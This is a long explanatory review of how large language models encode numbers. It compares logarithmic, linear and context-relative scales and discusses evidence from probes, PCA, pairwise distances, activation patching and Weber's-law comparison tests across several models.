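# Compressed and context-relative number representations in large language models

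## What would it mean for a number representation to be compressed, or relative to its context?

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, but people also use them to add prices, compare dates and estimate quantities. A model converts each number in a prompt into a long list of values, usually several thousand, and computes on that list rather than on an integer of the kind a calculator stores. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that published studies disagree about the form numbers take in these lists, with some finding logarithmic spacing, others even spacing along a line, and others circles or waves. A separate question is whether the list for 60 represents sixty itself or something closer to "near the top of the numbers mentioned so far". Compression and dependence on context both distort the ordinary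 number line, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other.

### From numeral to hidden state

A model receives text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and each token has an integer ID that selects a vector (a list of values) from a table, as described in *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of vocabulary affects models. A numeral's ID is not based on its value. In Meta's Llama-3, the numeral 9 has ID 24 and the numeral 10 has ID 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*), so any numerical order among the vectors has to come from training.

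Developers split numerals into tokens in different ways. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) ran the numbers 1 to 1,000 through several tokenizers and found that Microsoft's Phi-4 also keeps each number up to 999 whole. Even these models split longer numerals. GPT-4 splits 1337 into 133 and 7, so the first token is itself a number but has the wrong value. Adding a comma, as in 1,337, moves the split to the thousands, and *Tokenization counts* (2024) used this to study arithmetic errors.

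Whether a model uses whole-number or single-digit tokens changes what it has to compute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with whole-number tokens must produce 578 in a single step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can produce one digit per step. A finding about number representation in one family may therefore not hold in the other. Single-digit tokens are still in use, and *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 4 uses them.

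The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability methods:

h(layer k) = h(layer k − 1) + attention output + MLP output

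Before the first layer, the token 60 has the same vector in every prompt. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. The surrounding text can therefore affect the vector for 60 only through attention. In models that generate text from left to right, attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so a range mentioned after the 60 cannot change the hidden states at the 60.

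When a numeral is split into several tokens, no single hidden state necessarily contains all of it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that, in a Llama model with one billion parameters, the hidden state at a numeral's last token also contains the preceding token, which the researchers could read with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numerals of more than three tokens. Researchers commonly read the hidden state at the last token because it can include earlier parts of the numeral. Cacioli did so in the study of Weber's law for Mistral, which splits all 26 test numbers, whereas Llama-3 keeps 25 of them whole.

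### Weber's law

The terms for describing an internal number scale come from the psychology of perception. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how adults know which of two digits is larger. People might recall the answer from memory, count the gap between the digits, or compare digits as they compare lengths or weights. Participants pressed a button on the side of the larger digit, and they were faster for 9 against 5 than for 6 against 5, as Ballan (2012) recounts in *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison*. This distance effect favours the third explanation, because recalling an answer should take no longer when the digits are close.

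People tell two numbers apart more easily when the gap between them is larger, and they need a larger gap when the numbers are larger. Weber's law covers both regularities: the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is a fixed fraction of their size, ΔS/S = k. With a Weber fraction k of 0.20, a person who can just tell 10 from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. Cacioli puts human Weber fractions for numbers at 0.10 to 0.25. Under the law, performance depends on the ratio of the two numbers (the ratio effect), so a test for this effect has to vary ratio independently of distance. For example, the pairs 10 and 20, and 100 and 110, have equal distances but very different ratios. In ordinary sets of test pairs, ratio and distance are poorly separated; in the set that *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* used, their correlation was −0.90.

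Gustav Fechner explained Weber's law in the nineteenth century by supposing that the mind holds quantities on a logarithmic scale. The distance on that scale between n and a number larger by the fraction k is

ln(n(1 + k)) − ln(n) = ln(1 + k),

which does not depend on n. If the scale has the same amount of random noise everywhere, a 20% difference is equally easy to notice at any size. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, points out that a linear scale predicts the same behaviour if its noise grows in proportion to the number. In a later mathematical account, Dehaene (2007) gives the two ingredients separate symbols: the internal value for n has an average position q(n) and a spread w(n). Discrimination depends on how far q moves compared with w, so judgements alone do not settle the shape of q. Dehaene's 2003 article turned to recordings from monkeys' neurons,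 in which the response curves had equal widths on a logarithmic scale and unequal ones on a linear scale. Even there a power function fitted almost as well.

Researchers can measure the positions of numbers directly in a language model, but noise is harder to study. A given prompt produces essentially the same hidden states every time, so any blurring of a number must come from something other than random variation between runs, such as rounding, other information in the same vector, or differences between sentences.

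### Absolute, compressed and context-relative

Write h(n, c) for the hidden state of the number n in the context c, where c is everything else in the prompt. A representation is absolute if one fixed rule recovers n from h(n, c) in every context. The hidden state may still change with the context in other respects. A simple case is

h(n, c) = a + n·u + r(c),

where a is a constant vector, u is a fixed direction along which the hidden state moves as the number grows, and r(c) is whatever the context adds in other directions.

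A compressed representation replaces n with f(n), where f rises by smaller and smaller amounts as n grows. The usual candidates for f are ln(n) and n^b, where the compression exponent b is between 0 and 1. At b = 1 the scale is linear, and as b approaches 0 its shape approaches that of the logarithm, because (n^b − 1)/b tends to ln(n).

In a context-relative representation, the hidden state moves along u with the quantity

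z = (n − m)/s,

where m is the centre of the values that matter in the context and s is their spread. Compression concerns the shape of the scale; context-relativity concerns whether the context enters it. A logarithmic scale that stays the same in every prompt is both compressed and absolute. The quantity z is linear in n within any one prompt and yet relative. A model could also combine the two by taking logarithms first and then centring and rescaling them.

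Suppose the number 60 appears in two prompts, one with values from 0 to 100 and one with values from 40 to 60. The midpoint of the range, m, is 50 in both prompts, but half the range's width, s, is 50 in the first and 10 in the second.

| Scale | 60 among values from 0 to 100 | 60 among values from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 60 | 60 |
| Logarithmic, ln(n) | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Context-relative, (n − m)/s | 0.2 | 1.0 |

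On the relative scale, 60 in the narrow prompt has the same position as 100 in the wide one, and 60 in the wide prompt has the same position as 52 in the narrow one. If a researcher derives the rule n = 50 + 50z from the wide prompt and applies it to the narrow prompt, they will decode 60 as 100. This error doesn't occur on the logarithmic scale, where 60 is at 4.09 in both prompts and raising e to that power gives 60.

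A logarithmic scale therefore loses precision only when there is noise. An error of 0.05 on the scale becomes an error of about 3 at 60 and about 30 at 600, which is about 5% of the number in both cases, consistent with Weber's law. On the relative scale, the same error becomes 2.5 in the wide prompt and 0.5 in the narrow one, whatever the number, because precision depends on the range. The model can recover the true value from the relative scale only if it also has m and s, using n = m + s·z.

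A model that represents a number relative to its context may well still be able to recover the number itself. The other values are still in the prompt, where attention can reach them. The embedding of a token such as 60 also remains a term in the sum that makes up the residual stream at every later layer, although later layers can cancel it. A relative scale along one direction in one layer therefore does not mean that the model as a whole has lost the number, so a claim of context-relativity needs to specify the layer and direction.

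### What each scale keeps

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Numbers on football shirts only identify players, so any other set of distinct numbers would serve as well. Numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that preserves their order. Those on an interval scale can be multiplied by a positive constant and have a constant added, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Those on a ratio scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant.

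The logarithm preserves identity and order but not equal intervals, since the step from 10 to 20 covers 0.69 and the step from 100 to 110 covers 0.10. It turns equal ratios into equal distances, so 10 to 20 and 100 to 200 both cover 0.69. Within one prompt, the relative scale preserves identity, order and equal intervals, but subtracting m destroys ratios. In the wide prompt, 60 is twice 30, but their positions are 0.2 and −0.4. Between prompts, the relative scale does not preserve even order, because 55 in the narrow prompt has a higher position (0.5) than 60 in the wide one (0.2).

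Different tasks require a number representation to preserve different properties. Choosing the larger of two numbers requires order, finding a midpoint requires intervals, and calculating a percentage change requires ratios. Exact addition requires the identity of every digit, so a noisy logarithmic scale suits it poorly, because 998 and 999 are only about 0.001 apart in natural log units. A periodic representation, which encodes a number as its position in repeating cycles, can keep such neighbours well apart. A model could hold several of these representations in one hidden state, which is one reason why finding a scale does not show how the model uses it.

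### How researchers read a hidden state

The most common tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from hidden states. A linear probe predicts n as w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant. If it succeeds on numbers outside its training set, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But Barez and colleagues point out that this information may be left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses it. The probe may also have found a property that only correlates with the target, as digit count does with size, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also discusses the gap between good probe performance and the conclusions that researchers draw from it.

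In the Weber's law study, Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly at every layer and could not show which layer represented numbers best. Researchers can check for this problem by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. The training range also matters when testing whether a representation depends on context. Within a single range, n and (n − m)/s are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that can read one can read the other. To distinguish them, researchers must fit the probe in one range and test it in another.

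Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Cacioli used it to check the probe, requiring a correlation above 0.80 between the first component and the logarithm of the number. An axis found this way is prominent in the hidden states, but the model may not use it.

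Pairwise distances show how the numbers are arranged as a whole. Cacioli measured the distance between the hidden states of all 325 pairs of the 26 numbers and correlated these distances with those each scale predicts. On a linear scale, 10 and 100 are ten times as far apart as 1 and 10, while the two distances are equal on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression would give similar correlations, so the method cannot show that the scale is specifically logarithmic. This design also reveals little about context, because Cacioli averaged each number's hidden states over five sentences like "The number 60 is a quantity", which give no range of other values for the number to be relative to.

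Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers overwrite part of a model's internal activity with activity saved from a run on a different input, and observe the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a hidden state from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that hidden state carried information that the model used. A variant shifts the hidden state along a chosen direction, such as one found by a probe, and compares the effect with that of shifts along random directions.

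An unchanged answer after patching may mean only that the model also holds the same information elsewhere, and a changed answer may come about through a route that plays no part in normal processing, as Barez and colleagues warn. Patching can still test the two readings of 60 against each other. Researchers can take the hidden state at the 60 from the prompt that runs from 40 to 60, place it in the prompt that runs from 0 to 100, and ask the model for the number. A model that relies on an absolute representation should still answer 60, while one that relies on relative position should move towards 100.

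## Is the number scale inside a language model logarithmic or linear?

Published answers seem to contradict each other, largely because "linear" can describe either a scale or a readout. A scale is linear if equal steps in value take up equal distances. A readout is linear if a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries recovers the quantity, however the numbers are spaced. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that models place larger numbers closer together, much as a logarithmic scale does. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) concluded that the encoding is linear, but they used a weighted sum to recover the logarithm of each number.

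### Projecting numbers onto a line

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested six models of up to eight billion parameters on the numbers from 1 to 20 and on windows of 40 numbers around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt showed three numbers repeated after equals signs, then a fourth for the model to repeat, as in "7=7, 104=104, 12=12, 993=". They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases where the model then repeated the number correctly, so they measured how a model represents a number it is about to write.

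The researchers reduced these hidden states to one dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the numbers' values, while partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with them. They then averaged the positions in each window and fitted a ratio, β, between each step from one average to the next and the step before it. Because the windows lie at successive powers of ten, β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. For a scale of the form n^b, β equals 10^b, where b is the compression exponent.

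| Model | β from PCA | β from PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every model's scale is close to logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, the values range from almost logarithmic to steeper than linear, and Mistral-7B moves from one extreme to the other. The two columns often come from different layers, because the researchers chose the best-fitting layer for each method. They trust PCA more because PLS uses the true values to choose its direction, which they say distorts the spacing. That objection is fair, but PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which may not correspond to number size. This direction accounted for 31% to 60% of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were barely in order along it (a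 rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect order), so that model's β means little.

The choice of numbers causes a bigger problem. Each power of ten adds a digit, so an axis that recorded only the number of digits would also give a β of about 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for this with random strings of letters, matched in length to the numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings also fell into order, with rank correlations of 0.89 and β values of 0.53 and 0.60. The main direction, however, accounted for only about half as much variation as it did for numbers. In GPT-2 Large, the strings showed almost no order. Length could therefore explain part of the result in some models, but not in all.

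A test on consecutive numbers is less exposed to this problem. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one in *NumerosityVLM*, a study of how models count objects in pictures. They gave the language components of seven models the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100 and applied PCA to one intermediate layer. In four Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters, a logarithmic curve fitted the positions with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.93 to 0.95, against 0.70 to 0.76 for a straight line. An axis that recorded only digit count could reach an R² of at most 0.58 on the logarithmic fit, because 90 of these numbers have two digits. But neither curve fitted the older Vicuna-7B well, and the straight line did better in the text encoder of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures to captions.

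### Reading values with a linear probe

Zhu and colleagues gave 9,000 addition questions, with numbers of two to ten digits, to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. For every layer, they trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each input number from the hidden state at its last digit, and log₂ of the model's answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They used logarithms because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable fit, and they state that they did so in all their experiments. In the study of Weber's law, however, Cacioli describes this work as finding that linear targets suit the probes better than logarithmic ones.

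The probes had a high R² in every layer, but a probe can achieve this by reading only the number of digits. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length from two to ten digits, such a probe has an R² of about 0.99. To control for this, Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on a random number with the same number of digits as the real one, and these did consistently worse. In every layer, the probes trained on the real numbers recovered fewer than half of them to within 1%. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed flat bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again.

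Precision also fell as numbers grew longer. AlQuabeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of logarithmic compression, but noise that is uniform along a logarithmic scale would not produce the decline, because the 1% criterion is already relative to the number's size. The decline needs another explanation, such as the difficulty of combining more digits in one hidden state.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether Mistral-7B uses the number values that probes can read from its hidden states. They took hidden states from a run in which the first number was 9999 and copied them, one digit position at a time, into a run on 5678 + 1234. Replacing the state at the 8 in 5678 changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, the correct answer for 5679 + 1234. A probe can read 9999 from the copied state, but only the last digit affected the sum. For exact addition, this model appears to use the separate digits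 at the number tokens rather than the overall size that the probe finds there.

Shifting the answer's hidden state gave a different result. The researchers added a vector along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model produced. In layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger in 73% of 1,000 questions. One answer went from 6455 to 12515. The same shift left that answer unchanged in layers 25 to 30 and turned the output into nonsense in layers 0 to 5. But when the researchers calculated the shift that should produce a particular new value, the model kept giving its original answer. The direction therefore influences how large an answer is, but the position along it does not by itself determine the answer's value.

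### How a curve can pass for a straight line

AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithm is nearly straight over a short range. Suppose a model places each number n at ln(n), and a researcher converts positions back into numbers using a straight line between the ends of the range. Between 100 and 110, the line decodes 105 as 105.1, so the scale seems linear, but between 1 and 1,000 it decodes 32 as 502.

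A straight line can fit a logarithmic scale fairly well. Over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, it fits ln(n) with an R² of 0.80. A slightly noisy logarithm would therefore produce about the same R² as the 0.70 to 0.76 that Fu and colleagues found for their linear fits, so a good linear fit on its own is weak evidence of even spacing.

A probe can also straighten a curve over a long range if the hidden states bend through enough dimensions. The numbers 1, 10 and 100 have positions 0, 1 and 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and no straight-line rule turns 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 10 and 100. But suppose another entry of the hidden state contains the squares of those positions, 0, 1 and 4. Then the weighted sum

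1 − 31.5 × (position) + 40.5 × (position squared)

gives exactly 1, 10 and 100. The probe is linear in the entries of the hidden state, although the path of the numbers through that space is curved.

With so few entries, the rule fails on other numbers: it decodes 50 as 64, and 3 as about −5. More curved entries reduce the error, because

n = 1 + ln(n) + (ln n)²/2 + (ln n)³/6 + …

and the first eleven terms already give 99.2 for n = 100. A hidden state in Mistral-7B has 4,096 entries, which leaves plenty of room for a weighted sum that approximates n even if the most prominent axis is logarithmic. The reverse is also possible. A large probe could extract log₂(n) from hidden states whose main axis is evenly spaced, so the success of Zhu and colleagues' probes does not establish a logarithmic scale any more than a linear one.

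Large probes can also fit their training numbers but fail on new ones. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, trained probes to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, one probe had an R² of 0.99 on its training examples and −2.92 on new ones. A negative R² means that always guessing the average would have been more accurate. Methods that do not fit a target, such as PCA or distances between hidden states, are better for finding the shape of the scale, and in these studies their results mostly point to a compressed one.

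### Mixed notation and ordinary text

If a model has one scale for size, the same probe should work for 580 and for 5.8 × 10². Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this with questions that paired a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Like Zhu and colleagues, they trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number from the hidden state at its last token.

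A probe trained on both notations in Mistral-7B recovered the values with a median error of 2.3% and an R² above 0.998, which is more accurate than digit count alone would allow. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and the R² was 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the smaller error to the probes overfitting the questions' fixed format. They suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, and that a model may store them in different parts of the hidden state, so a single linear probe cannot read them all.

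Their probes also transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A single probe trained on both notations could recover the number from either format within one kind of question. However, the results on scientific papers give little reason to expect the representation to be absolute across ordinary text.

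Bassi and Tomar's results on web text are similar. Their best probes for order of magnitude had an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples in three models. When they averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude and applied PCA, they found no clear number line and needed four or five components to explain 90% of the variance. AlQuabeh and Fu found tidy curves using short, repetitive prompts in which little varies except the number.

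Yuchi and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the larger of two numbers from a model's hidden state at the end of each question. Across seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters, the classifier was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models themselves were right only 50% to 70% of the time, although they made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that has since been superseded, answered 94% correctly.

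Part of this gap comes from how the models were prompted. The classifier was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while each model was given one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was the answer in the example. With the example's numbers swapped, Llama-2 always chose the first. Giving the models up to five examples improved their answers, but the smaller models still performed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

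The model also seems to use more than two positions on a logarithmic scale when it compares numbers. When the researchers compared the two sizes predicted by their log₂ probes, they did no better than chance on numbers within about 15% of each other. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on these close pairs.

Fine-tuning the models on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Training them at the same time to make the classifier more accurate raised it to 95%, but doing the same for the log₂ probe did not help. Better answers therefore came with a clearer internal comparison rather than a more precise scale. However, Yuchi and colleagues did not alter hidden states during a run to test which ones the models used.

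### Jumps at 10 and 100

A logarithmic curve is smooth, so a purely logarithmic scale should have no jump between 9 and 10. Cacioli tested this in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, using six models with four to nine billion parameters. The study measured distances between the hidden states for the numbers from 4 to 20 and compared them with two predictions. The first used logarithmic distance alone, and the second added a fixed amount whenever two numbers had different digit counts. The second prediction fitted better in every model, at all the middle and late layers Cacioli had chosen in advance for the main test.

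The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. On a purely logarithmic scale, the ratio would be about 1.05 in this range, because ln(10/9) is 0.105 and the average of the other steps is 0.100. Around 15, where the digit count does not change, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07.

The same pattern appeared between 70 and 130, with a break at 100. The added amount improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much there as at 10, which Cacioli attributes to a larger change in the format of the numbers. The range may also contribute. On a natural logarithmic scale, 70 to 130 spans 0.62, compared with 1.61 for 4 to 20, so an added amount of the same size affects the prediction much more. At 150, where no digit is added, the improvement was small.

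The tokenizer may be one cause of the jump, since four of the model families use one more token for 10 than for 9. But Llama-3 uses a single token for each, and the step from 9 to 10 was still 1.57 times the average in its instruction-tuned version. A model does not receive the individual characters inside a token, so Llama-3 must have learned to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers from how texts use them. Temperatures showed no similar jump between cold and hot, which suggests that a familiar verbal category is not enough to create one. A model also doesn't need to be able to name the category to show a jump. Gemma and Qwen could report roughly where two-digit numbers begin, but Llama, Mistral and Phi could not.

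The jump had a small effect on comparisons. When asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models separated the two answers more strongly if the numbers lay on opposite sides of 10, even when the logarithmic distance between them was the same. In Llama-3-8B, Cacioli also shifted hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The shift changed the strength of the model's preference considerably at layer 5 but hardly at all at layer 16, although the jump is more pronounced in the middle layers.

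These results show that digit count is part of the geometry, and digit count can be mistaken for a logarithmic scale. It rises by one at every power of ten, so over a wide range of numbers it grows roughly as the logarithm does. A logarithmic scale would also separate 20, 40 and 80, which digit count alone cannot do because all three have two digits.

An evenly spaced scale with a jump at 10 could match the logarithmic fits that Fu and colleagues found between 1 and 100, with an R² of 0.93, only if the step from 9 to 10 were about 60 times an ordinary step. The largest such ratio that Cacioli found was 2.29. Cacioli measured distances in the whole hidden state rather than along one axis, so the comparison is rough, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the Qwen models compress numbers within the two-digit range as well.

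Digits also affect which numbers a model treats as alike. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in these ratings. Adding edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one numeral into the other, raised this to 73%. Edit distance combined with ordinary numerical distance accounted for 57%. The numerals 100 and 200 differ by one digit, as do 100 and 101, so the two pairs are equally close by edit distance. They can't be equally close on any single smooth scale of size.

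## Do language models follow Weber's law when they compare quantities?

Weber's law describes behaviour, specifically how often a person, an animal or a model correctly picks the larger of two quantities. The distances between a model's hidden states show only how numbers are arranged, so relating them to accuracy requires an assumption about noise.

### Why different scales predict the same law

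As before, let q(n) be the average internal position of the number n, and w(n) the spread of the noise around it. A small increase Δn moves the average position by q′(n)·Δn, where q′(n) is the slope of the scale at n. Suppose an observer notices the increase once this movement reaches a fixed multiple c of the spread. The smallest noticeable difference is then

Δn = c · w(n) / q′(n).

On a logarithmic scale, q(n) = ln(n) and the slope is 1/n. If the spread has the same value w everywhere, Δn = c·w·n, which is a fixed fraction of n. On a linear scale, q(n) = n and the slope is 1. If the spread grows in proportion to the number, so that w(n) = w·n, which psychologists call scalar variability, the formula again gives Δn = c·w·n. Swapping the two kinds of noise breaks the law, because Δn then stays constant on the linear scale and grows as n² on the logarithmic scale.

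Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show that these are two of infinitely many combinations of scale and noise that produce Weber's law. Any smoothly rising scale produces it with the right pattern of noise. On a power scale n^b, the law holds for every positive b, provided the noise also grows as n^b. A compression exponent measured from hidden states therefore cannot show whether a model's comparisons follow the law.

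The logarithmic and linear accounts also agree closely about pairs that are further apart. Park and Starns (2015), in *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, analysed the answers of 110 students who judged which of two groups of dots was larger. In the logarithmic account, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ( ln(L/S) / (√2·w) ),

where L and S are the larger and smaller numbers and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The linear account with scalar variability gives

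P(correct) = Φ( (L − S) / (w·√(L² + S²)) ).

Both formulas depend only on the ratio L/S. The students' median w was 0.16, at which both formulas predict 68% correct for 10 dots against 9. For a ratio of 4 to 3, they predict 90% and 89%.

Park and Starns used response times to separate the two accounts. The students were slower and less accurate when comparing 21 dots with 18 than when comparing 12 with 9. Under the linear model that Park and Starns considered, the extra noise should have made them faster. Researchers can't use response times this way with language models, because a model that answers with a single token runs through the same layers for easy and hard pairs. They have to rely on accuracy, the model's confidence or its hidden states.

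### Similarity as a stand-in for response time

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) examined the hidden states of six models with 110 to 140 million parameters each, including BERT and GPT-2. They gave the models the numbers from 1 to 9, as digits and as words, without asking for any comparison. They assumed that the more similar two numbers' hidden states are, the longer it would take to tell the numbers apart.

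Similarity fell steadily as the distance between two numbers grew, and a straight line fitted the averages with an R² of 0.95. A declining exponential in the ratio of the two numbers fitted with an R² of 0.79. Shah and colleagues also looked for the size effect, in which people find it harder to compare 8 with 9 than 1 with 2, although the distance is the same. They found it clearly for digits (0.84) but only weakly for number words (0.52 to 0.60).

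However, their test of the size effect cannot distinguish a compressed scale from an evenly spaced one. They grouped pairs by the smaller number and averaged the similarities within each group. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 have an average distance of 4.5, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 has a distance of 1, so an evenly spaced number line would also show a size effect.

When the researchers placed the numbers on the single line that best preserved the distances between them, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the numbers' logarithms. In GPT-2's results, averaged over all layers and formats, 2 fell between 7 and 8. The similarities averaged by distance looked human-like even though the numbers were out of order.

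### Distances between 1 and 1,000

Cacioli's study of Weber's law used larger models, a much wider range and actual comparisons. The main tests covered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have had further training to follow requests. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B. The 26 numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. The study also included 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

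Distances between hidden states matched a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in all 96 combinations tested (two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 later layers). For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The fit was looser in Qwen, where logarithmic distance accounted for at most 54% of the variation in most layers, compared with up to 88% in Llama. The logarithmic pattern was as clear in the base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning, as in the tuned version, so it comes from the original training on text.

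The best-fitting compression exponent for numbers was about 0.01 in all three tuned models. On such a scale, the step from 100 to 200 is only 2% longer than the step from 10 to 20, so the scale is practically logarithmic. Getting the same value in three different models may mean that the fitting procedure stopped at the lowest exponent it allowed, in which case the true spacing could be even more compressed. The results for durations were less clear because, in Llama, a power function fitted them better than the logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers.

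Digit count explains only part of the pattern. Logarithmic distance accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation on its own, and digit count for 8% to 15%. Cacioli also tested 26 nouns that were about as probable in text as the numbers, and the hidden states for these nouns formed no comparable gradient.

The choice of numbers, however, left little chance of finding a periodic representation. Every value above 15 is a multiple of ten, and all multiples of ten have the same position in cycles of length 2, 5 and 10. Sixteen of the 26 numbers therefore coincide in all three cycles, as do 5 and 15, so these cycles would add no distance for 121 of the 325 pairs. Cacioli planned a separate search for periodic structure only if the fit of the simpler scales fell below an R² of 0.20, which it never did. (The study gives the lowest value as 0.68, in one place as a correlation and in another as an R²,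 but R² was above 0.20 either way.) The variation left over from a good logarithmic fit across three orders of magnitude could still contain cycles, but the study did not examine it.

The pattern is also much weaker over a short range. In the later study of jumps at 10 and 100, Cacioli measured distances among 13 numbers between 70 and 130. At the best layer of each of six models, these distances had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44 with logarithmic distance alone. Adding a fixed distance for crossing 100 raised the correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68. Some of the drop is expected, because sizes vary less within a short range, so other properties of the numerals matter more. But Weber's law is about small differences, such as 100 against 110, and the evidence for a logarithmic scale is weakest there.

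### Comparing quantities in words

To measure behaviour, Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3.00. Cacioli used these expressions to keep the models from simply comparing digits.

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
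| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

In Llama and Qwen, the ratio of the two quantities predicted the answers better than their difference did, as Weber's law requires, but in Mistral the difference was the better predictor. Cacioli had decided in advance to count the hypothesis as supported only if both Llama and Mistral showed the ratio effect, so it failed.

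The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but their intervals are too wide for this to be strong evidence of human-like precision. Qwen's interval runs from a 4% to a 153% difference. Qwen's errors depended on the ratio between the quantities, but it was highly confident even on close pairs.

Llama's accuracy also changed less with ratio than a Weber fraction of 0.20 implies. It rose from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at a ratio of 3.00. An observer with constant noise on a logarithmic scale who needs a 20% difference to be right 75% of the time would be right about 57% of the time at 1.05 and almost always at 3.00. Noise on a number scale can't explain why Llama chose the smaller quantity in one out of nine pairs with a threefold difference. Misreading an expression or favouring one answer position could, although a position preference would also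 have lowered accuracy on the close pairs.

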